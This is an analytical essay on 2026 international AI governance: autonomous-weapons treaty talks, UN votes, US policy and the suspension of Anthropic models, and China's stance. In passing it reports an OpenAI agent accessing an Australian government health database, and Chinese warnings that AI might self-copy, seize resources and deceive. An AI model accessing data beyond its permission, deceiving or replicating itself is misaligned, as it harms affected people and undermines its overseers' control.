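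The decision about negotiations fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message that day, Guterres repeated his appeal for a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, according to a Guardian account summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

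The parties reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Guterres's 2026 deadline was missed, and on 24 November he again asked the Security Council for urgent negotiations (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

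All the parties, including the United States, Russia and China, had accepted a text about what the rules might contain before some of them refused to start negotiating a treaty. This is weak support for claim 2, that frontrunners accept conditional limits they expect to control. The CCW's consensus rule lets any party block anything it dislikes, and in 2023 the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all defended the CCW as the right forum. The United States opposed a veto in the atomic talks of 1946, but it now expects to be outvoted and relies on one. However, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Poland also preferred the CCW, and they have less reason to expect control over the outcome.

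Treaty supporters have a way around the veto. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), any state can propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that say they want negotiations would be enough. However, the conference might produce a treaty without the states whose weapons matter most, as happened with the nuclear ban of 2017. Supporters may prefer a slower process that includes the United States and Russia.

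### A treaty of bans and rules

Most treaty supporters favour a "two-tier" treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict how armed forces develop and use the others. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked the Review Conference for a similar treaty and a one-year deadline for negotiating it.

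Supporters mainly argue that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, and that machines can't be trusted with those judgements. They also worry about who would answer for an unlawful killing. These reasons have little to do with a state's place in the AI race. But Egypt's delegate did bring up rank in 2023, blaming the lack of progress on some states' "misguided belief that absolute dominance in these domains can be maintained".

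Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium. Its delegate argued against restrictions, saying that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could be more effective than human operators and make fewer errors.

The United States has preferred voluntary principles. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which other governments could endorse without taking on legal duties. The Trump administration went further in its objections and in 2025 voted against another resolution, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva about military AI in general. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

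### China's narrow ban

China has said that it supports a ban, but its definition of the banned weapon is very narrow. In a working paper for the expert group in 2018, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and develops in ways that humans don't expect.

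A commander would have little use for a weapon that nobody can call off and that attacks anyone it encounters, so China would give up almost nothing by banning such weapons. A drone that searches for a particular type of vehicle and can be recalled by its operator would be outside the ban, even if it picked each target without human help. China also said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of the first kind of weapon, but not its development.

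China's position is poor evidence for claim 3, that laggards prefer prohibitions to triggers. China has endorsed a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that it could still build most of what its armed forces might want. It may sincerely fear uncontrollable weapons, but it would have chosen much the same definition if it only wanted credit for supporting a ban.

China's explanation of its 2023 vote fits this reading. Its delegate complained that the resolution confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons", a broader class. Other governments also know that such wording matters. At the same meeting, Egypt alleged that the definition in the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions was designed to suit what certain states produce.

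The expert group's definition has also narrowed. In September 2025 its chair's draft covered systems that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which describes a long argument over whether to add "identify". By December the provisional text covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target, as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2026) shows. If a human identified twenty possible targets and a weapon chose which to attack, the weapon would meet the September definition but arguably not the December one. Each added condition makes the text easier for military powers to accept and gives them more room to design weapons that fall outside it.

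### Do the votes follow military rank?

No official ranking of autonomous weapons programmes exists, but nuclear weapons are a crude sign of which states invest most in military technology. When the First Committee voted on the resolution in 2025, four of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it (Britain, France, India and Pakistan), four voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea), and China abstained. Of the other 160 states that took part, 152 (95 percent) voted for it, seven abstained, and only Belarus voted against it.

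Strong military powers were much more likely than other states to oppose the resolution, but they still split evenly. Britain and France have advanced arms industries and voted yes. So did South Korea, which faces a hostile neighbour and has an obvious use for automated defences. Pakistan votes yes and has argued for a new CCW protocol, even though it says autonomous weapons have already been used in its conflict with India.

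Weaker states that oppose the resolutions usually do so for political reasons. Belarus is Russia's closest ally, and Mali and Niger had military governments that were moving closer to Moscow when they voted no in 2023. Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, has no visible AI programme to protect, but it abstained in committee in 2025 and then voted no in the full Assembly. It also opposed that year's resolutions on military AI and on AI in nuclear command.

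American allies are harder to classify. Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on an operative paragraph that the United States opposed. Poland and Turkey, both NATO members, abstained on the whole text. Turkey is a major exporter of armed drones, so its arms industry could explain its vote just as well as its NATO membership. In 2023, Turkey told the committee that weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable, but that existing law should be enough.

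Ukraine fits none of these patterns. It has strong reasons to automate its drones while it is fighting Russia, and the UN lists for the 2025 committee vote show no vote by Ukraine. But by the Review Conference a year later, it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Fear of a rival's weapons can evidently give a government reason to support limits even when its own military needs give it reason to oppose them.

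A related vote suggests that owning the weapons in question matters more than general military strength. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France joined the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea in opposing it, although both say they keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, which put fewer demands on their own forces.

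These votes support part of the hypothesis that a state's place in the AI race shapes whether it favours a ban. The United States, which leads in AI, now opposes even talks about a binding treaty, and middle powers mostly favour them. But the United States became an opponent without changing rank. China trails it but has not acted as if it wants a real ban, and Russia, which is much further behind, is the most consistent opponent.

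### What these votes can't show about superintelligence

A non-binding vote for talks commits a state to very little. In October 2026, 163 of the 193 UN members, or 84 percent, voted to call for negotiations. A month earlier, only 70 of the 128 CCW parties, or 55 percent, had said they supported moving to negotiations under that treaty. The two groups of states differ, and some governments may not have stated a position, but the gap suggests that many yes votes reflect weak support for negotiations.

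Autonomous weapons are also already in use. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with autonomous functions have raised concerns. Governments can see what these weapons do on a battlefield, and a ban would take them away from armed forces that depend on them. Nobody has superintelligence, so a ban on it would take away only a hoped-for advantage. That could make governments more willing to accept the ban, or less willing if they expect the advantage to be enormous.

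A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict a military use of AI, but even the strictest proposal would leave companies free to train more capable models and sell them to civilians. A prohibition on superintelligence would stop some of that work, so it would hold back the American and Chinese technology industries as well as the two countries' armed forces. Middle powers that vote for rules on weapons have not shown that they would give up advanced civilian AI.

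Autonomous weapons and superintelligence also differ in whom they endanger. An autonomous weapon mostly threatens its targets and nearby civilians, and its owner may gain from using it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its owner too. A government could therefore reject limits on autonomous weapons and accept a ban on superintelligence without contradicting itself. Russia argues that its weapons make fewer errors than people, but that argument would do little to defend a system that nobody could control.

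None of these resolutions offered states a choice between a ban and a capability trigger. The two-tier treaty sorts weapons by how they choose targets and how well humans can control them, and its rules would apply whether or not a system had crossed a threshold of general ability. The votes show which governments want binding rules on one kind of weapon, but not whether they would prefer a ban or a capability trigger for advanced AI.

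## The United States as frontrunner

The question of whether the United States would stop developing more capable AI came up on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, including loss of human control. The weapons votes did not address that question. The Council's meeting was its first specifically on such risks, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

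### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The French argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The UN's scientific panel on AI had just published an account of the July attack on Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

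The scheduled briefers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Swartz (2026) reports in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* that Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that governments worldwide now needed to intervene because of the risks, and that companies could not simply regulate themselves. They also said that no single actor should dominate AI.

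Donald Trump had given the General Assembly the opposite message the day before. He called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" and compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and promised to keep it ahead. He also said the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers when necessary.

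In the same speech, Trump asked the world to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". American officials have since used the new term for AI in general, including systems far less capable than those the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave the American position to the Council. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Anews reports that he called his country "the leader in frontier superintelligence" and argued that it had already acted to keep development safe, so there was "not a reason to pause". He cited testing with the leading laboratories, cooperation on fixing software flaws, and clearer guidance on how existing laws apply to harmful uses. He said other governments should regulate on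 behalf of their own people, as American legislators would for Americans.

### How far the speeches support claim 1

Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in much the same words in September 2025. Bengio spoke shortly before him at that meeting. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio told the Council that scientists did not know how to make advanced AI reliably follow instructions, and endorsed international "red lines" backed by technical verification. In February 2026 Kratsios repeated the rejection in India, at a session about exporting American AI. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he said real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", which other countries could buy from the United States. An international regulator might hinder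 those sales, so the American objection may be partly commercial.

The refusal has therefore been steady for at least a year. In September 2026, Kratsios explicitly ruled out a pause for the first time, probably because more people were asking for one. Eleven days before the meeting, Amodei had published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

This gives qualified support to claim 1, that frontrunners resist prohibitions. Kratsios was not turning down a mutual ban, because nobody at the Council had proposed a treaty that would also bind China. He was also talking about AI in general, so he did not address a prohibition limited to superintelligence in the strict sense. He objected to global governance as such, which would include a capability trigger run by an international body as well as a ban. China did not back the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries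 either when they called for binding safety measures before the General Assembly, which makes it harder to attribute the American refusal to being in the lead.

The Trump administration links the American lead in AI to its dislike of regulation. In the opening section of an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Truthdig opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating the lead as a matter of national security lets the administration oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

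The model by Roussel and colleagues can describe Trump's view of the race. He told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", which suggests he sees a very high winner's advantage, W. He has also called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", which puts his estimate of the cost of losing control, C, close to zero. In the model, a frontrunner with a clear lead and a racing rival will also race if C is low, but will pause if C is high enough. A president who had the same lead and ambition to win but feared disaster more could therefore decide to pause.

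### A secret threshold that halts nothing

Claim 2, that frontrunners accept triggers they expect to control, needs separate evidence. The most relevant text is the June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a capability threshold in three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
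2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codebreaking, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

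The United States would control nearly everything about this threshold, because the NSA is an American agency, the tests are secret, and no foreign government has a part in the decision. But crossing the threshold doesn't stop anything. The developer's participation is voluntary throughout, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The threshold places no duty on the developer, so it isn't a capability trigger in the sense used here.

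The government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to check unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, a process that began under Joe Biden. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the June order the Trump administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which seems to understate CAISI's role. These arrangements let the government learn what a model can do but don't commit anyone to act on the result.

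Even an earlier draft of the order, which would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, did not impose a halt, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Trump ruled out compulsion. If control were enough to make a trigger acceptable, Washington should have readily accepted an NSA threshold with a compulsory delay.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

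On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter citing national security powers. He demanded that the company suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

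Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all its customers. The company said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that restricted Fable 5's use for some cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

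The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The June order, however, had said developers would not need approval.

This episode is the best evidence for claim 2. The US government took a leading American model off the market because of what it might help people do, even though investors warned that the delay would help Chinese competitors catch up. The government alone decided when the suspension began and ended.

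But the government had published no threshold for the suspension, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger it, and the next developer can't know either. The directive restricted access to two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. It was also aimed at foreigners, so it may have been meant to keep a useful tool from rivals as much as to prevent a disaster. Politics may also have played a part, since the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company had been at odds with the White House for much of the year.

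The administration seems to prefer choosing when to intervene over being bound by any rule that would require it to. That discretion is of little use to other governments, which can't rely on Washington to stop the next dangerous model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and it runs to a single page. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

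- It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

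None of these layers includes a threshold that would trigger a halt. The Accord lists kinds of danger but sets no level at which they become unacceptable. It calls for problems to be fixed but imposes no duty to stop training or withhold a model in the meantime. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise to stop if safeguards fell short.

The outside audits could still be useful, since the companies now do much of their own testing, but their value will depend on details that the Accord leaves open. The Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White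 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Such a law would make the audits compulsory, but it would still lack a threshold unless Congress added one.

Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with the June order, which gave the government a role in examining models before release. The companies now do more of their own oversight, and the Accord does not use the NSA's threshold.

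Trump also signed an order on the same day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This could complicate negotiations over a ban. If the American definition covers today's chatbots, officials in Washington would likely read a treaty prohibiting "superintelligence" as a ban on AI in general.

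### Same rank, different policy

The United States was also the frontrunner in 2024, but it behaved quite differently then. At Seoul in May, it and 26 other states planned to identify thresholds for severe risks. In December the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations lists as a signature event of the American presidency that month. Blinken warned that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, a US government editorial. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked him for American leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Twenty-one months later, Kratsios refused in the same Council to let dialogue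 "drift" towards global governance.

The United States stayed in first place throughout, so its rank can't explain this change. The size of its lead might explain it if officials had come to fear that China was about to overtake them, but Trump was claiming a large lead at the time. In the formal models, a large lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to wait.

The change of president is the most obvious explanation, and the timing fits. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as soon as he returned to office. It then lists a July 2025 action plan for removing burdensome regulations and a December 2025 order to protect American AI innovation.

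The two administrations differ less than the speeches suggest, though. Biden's government also wanted to keep the lead, and restricted AI exports under a "diffusion framework" that put even India in a second tier of partners. Trump repealed the framework and encouraged exports instead. The Seoul plan didn't oblige anyone to halt, so Biden's support for it doesn't show that he would have accepted a ban. Being in the lead may make any American president reluctant to stop, but presidents can still disagree about testing, regulation and the UN.

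Beliefs about risk help to explain why policy shifted again in 2026 under the same president. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, link the June order to reports that new models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The administration, though it disliked regulation, then set up a secret test for that ability. It was mostly concerned about cyberattacks, which officials could recognise as a familiar security problem. Its concern did not extend to the loss of human control, a risk Trump later dismissed.

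The technology industry influenced how far the order went. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but called it off after executives had gathered at the White House, because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed in June had the shorter preview period.

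But industry leaders disagree about whether to slow down. By September, Altman and Elon Musk had publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. If the heads of the leading laboratories could dictate policy, Kratsios would have been more welcoming to the international cooperation that two of them had just requested. They appear to have more influence when they ask for fewer rules, perhaps because the president already wants fewer.

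The United States probably turned broadly against international rules because the president changed, and it probably made a limited return to testing because of alarm about cyberattacks. Lobbying then helped keep that testing short and voluntary. None of these explanations depends on a change in the country's place in the race.

### American dissent

Some Americans want the government to do what Kratsios ruled out. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. She used "ban" in its strict sense, and added that this could not wait until 2027.

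Ansari was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He asked researchers to leave the "default path", a much weaker request than a ban.

Ansari's post doesn't specify whether China would also have to accept the pause or the ban. One representative's post is poor evidence of what Congress would pass. Even if a majority in Congress supported a domestic ban, the Senate might still not consent to a treaty, just as it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty under Clinton.

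The dissent shows that people can accept that their country leads and still disagree about what it should do. A majority in the Future of Life Institute's US poll favoured holding off on superintelligence, so the country's lead alone does not determine what Americans want.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed any "globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". He has allowed for narrow arrangements with Beijing, such as a channel for reporting AI incidents. At home, his new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy, has until early February 2027 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead.

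## China's position and its talks with Washington

China is the clearest test of claim 3, that laggards prefer bans to capability triggers, because it is close behind the United States and has companies that can compete. At the Security Council meeting where Michael Kratsios saw no reason to pause, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked for more international rules on AI. He didn't ask for a ban, though he had a good opening to do so because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had come to the same meeting to urge governments to intervene.

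### Fu Cong's speech

Fu asked governments to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with dangers from AI itself and misuse by terrorists and criminals. According to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, the state news agency, he wanted them to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a global governance framework with broad support. The UN would be the main forum, and developing countries would have more say. On military AI, he urged caution and said humans should always make the final decision.

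He also attacked the United States without naming it. dpa-AFX, a financial news agency, quotes him in English condemning "certain major Powers' attempt to maintain their technological edge through monopoly". He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and that blocs which force countries to take sides would split technical standards and endanger global security. He recommended open-source cooperation instead. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), which relays the state broadcaster, also reports the accusation of monopoly in Chinese. Xinhua left it out, perhaps because Xi Jinping was due at the White House the next day.

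Fu's proposals in the speech covered misuse, emergencies and technical standards, and none of them would stop a company from training a more capable model. The Russian trade publication CNews, following Politico, read the speech as a call for restrictions on AI, which is true only in a loose sense. Open-source cooperation would even make a halt harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a published model. A capability trigger that took effect after publication would be too late to control the copies already made.

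Fu had made a similar complaint in December 2024, at the Council meeting that Antony Blinken chaired. According to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), he said AI was not a pie for a small group to divide, and China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". China's position hardly changed between the two speeches, although American policy changed a great deal.

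### Rules alongside a right to develop

Xi warned about AI while defending China's right to develop it. "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He then asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a reference to American limits on chip exports, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

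The conference also produced an action plan from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026), a republished commentary by a social media account of the state broadcaster, describes several of the plan's items. China offers to help other countries obtain computing power and good training data, and to write technical standards with them. On safety, it promises to share information and cooperate in emergencies. These measures are meant to spread AI and manage its accidents, and would not limit how capable it becomes.

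China's cyberspace regulator has gone further in describing the danger. In 2025, its annually updated AI Safety Governance Framework warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" after which an AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition, published on 14 September, added that AI was increasingly able to deceive. The same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that alarmed researchers at Anthropic.

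Beijing therefore accepts the premise behind a ban on superintelligence, that humans could lose control of a very capable system. But it doesn't ask for a prohibition or a halt in any of these statements, or name a capability at which developers would have to stop. It takes a similar position on military AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend" and asked for responsible use, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

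China wants rules that let it keep developing AI. It is not choosing between bans and capability triggers, which is a problem for claim 3.

### The *Qiushi* article

The strongest Chinese warning came on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an 智能爆发, usually translated as "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), notes that some Chinese readers prefer the looser translation "intelligence burst". In English, a burst could be any sudden advance, whereas an intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

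Observers disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view. The article does not call for slower development.

The cyberspace regulator had described a similar idea a year earlier, but now a journal of *Qiushi*'s standing had printed it. *Qiushi* sometimes publishes articles that fit closely with government plans. On 16 October, for example, it ran an article by Liu Yunjie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who called computing power a matter of national security and proposed a "high-speed rail" network to connect the country's data centres. A week before, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had issued guidelines for a national computing network, according to Ginger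 River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. A similar directive on loss of control would greatly strengthen the case that the November article was a signal of government plans. Without one, the article is better evidence that Party editors consider the danger respectable to discuss than it is of any such plans.

Even if the article signals policy, the policy would be to continue development with greater caution. *Qiushi* had published Liu's case for more computing power only a month earlier. The two articles fit the official formula, which Fu also used, of giving equal weight to development and security.

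Chinese companies also show little sign of expecting a halt. Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". These companies seem to jacquesthibs to have started believing in AI that matches humans but not yet in superintelligence, though he adds that opinion on this can shift quickly.

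### Why a laggard may refuse a freeze

Being behind may itself make the danger seem less urgent. Mint reports that engineers at some of China's top laboratories think their models are too far behind the American ones to threaten anybody's survival. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. The model by Roussel and colleagues assumes that both states agree on how much harm losing control would do. If the laggard expects less harm because it hasn't yet seen the most capable systems, it will be even harder to persuade to pause than the model predicts.

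Chinese officials also worry about other threats. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He listed six risks, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti's summary of a Newsweek report. The first was that hostile forces could use foreign models to undermine the Party's rule. The others were attacks on infrastructure, theft of data by foreign spies, export restrictions, challenges to social control and the use of AI in war. Falling behind would make several of these worse, so Chen has reason to want better Chinese models.

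American export controls give China another reason to refuse a freeze. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. On 16 November, the day the *Qiushi* article appeared, the US Commerce Department also restricted their remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. If China agreed to stop training while these controls remained, it would still be short of chips when it resumed, and the United States would have added to its own stock in the meantime.

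Many in China suspect that the leading country's safety proposals are meant to protect its lead. When Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down in September, the Party-run tabloid *Global Times* accused him of a "hidden agenda", according to Vesti. The tabloid objected to recommendations that would cut China off from American hardware and expertise. In its commentary on the Shanghai conference, the broadcaster argued more generally that countries that got ahead early naturally want to lock in their advantage and use governance rules to do so.

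The *Global Times* has a better case against the chip restrictions than against the slowdown. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China would catch up sooner. But if the Americans slowed down while tightening the supply of chips, the gap could stay as wide as before, and China would have helped preserve it by agreeing.

American officials have done little to calm the suspicion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead", and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

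China also hopes to catch up, which a freeze would prevent. In October the Party newspaper *People's Daily* responded to online complaints that the country was wasting AI on short video dramas. It called the competition a marathon and said work on high-end chips was continuing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *官媒：中国AI发展未跑偏 无需崇洋媚外*. Liu's article in *Qiushi* cites tests in which data centres 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model together at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. If that holds for the largest training runs, China could make up for some of its shortage of good chips by pooling the chips in distant data centres.

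The laboratories are more cautious. At a Beijing conference in January, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said Chinese teams were confident they could reproduce a method within months once somebody had proved it could work. He was less sure they could invent the next one, and said much would depend on whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

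A state in this position should oppose a freeze, as India opposed the nuclear test ban in 1996. But it has less reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence, because a team that is good at reproducing proven methods could still catch up below that limit. On the reasoning in claim 4, Beijing should be much more open to the Statement on Superintelligence than to a general moratorium. Chinese officials haven't drawn this distinction in public. They may think superintelligence is too remote to be worth a treaty, or they may not trust Washington to stop at the limit. They may also dislike the foreign inspectors that any serious ban would need.

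### Standing without concessions

A less flattering interpretation is that Beijing talks about governance because this improves its standing without requiring it to give anything up. At the Shanghai conference, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). Fu described the organisation to the Security Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. China had not offered to forgo any training runs, but after that meeting CNews reported that the UN secretary-general had taken Beijing's side, because he too had warned of risks that governments could not ignore.

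As long as the United States rejects global AI governance altogether, China can easily support it without having to negotiate the details. A promise to keep AI "under human control" is also hard to break, since nobody has defined how much control is enough.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this interpretation. *Qiushi* is written for Party officials, and the regulator's framework for Chinese developers, so neither seems intended to impress foreign diplomats. A government interested only in appearances might have proposed a ban that it expected its rival to refuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Beijing could propose a similar ban on superintelligence now. It may be holding back because Washington or Chinese companies might take the proposal seriously, or because the developing countries whose support it wants are asking for access to AI.

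Chinese leaders can be worried about AI and still be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. An offer to give something up would be better evidence that they are willing than another speech. They could offer, for instance, to keep models above a stated level of capability from open release, or to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. They have not publicly offered either.

### The Washington summit

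Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI became a formal subject of cooperation at the Washington summit, which began on 24 September. Xi told Trump that their countries shared a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Two days later the governments issued separate statements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details. *HELLO, AMERICA*, from a satirical newsletter by therandomarchivist, includes a passage that appears to come from the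 White House statement. It calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives their purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which doesn't commit either side to any limit.

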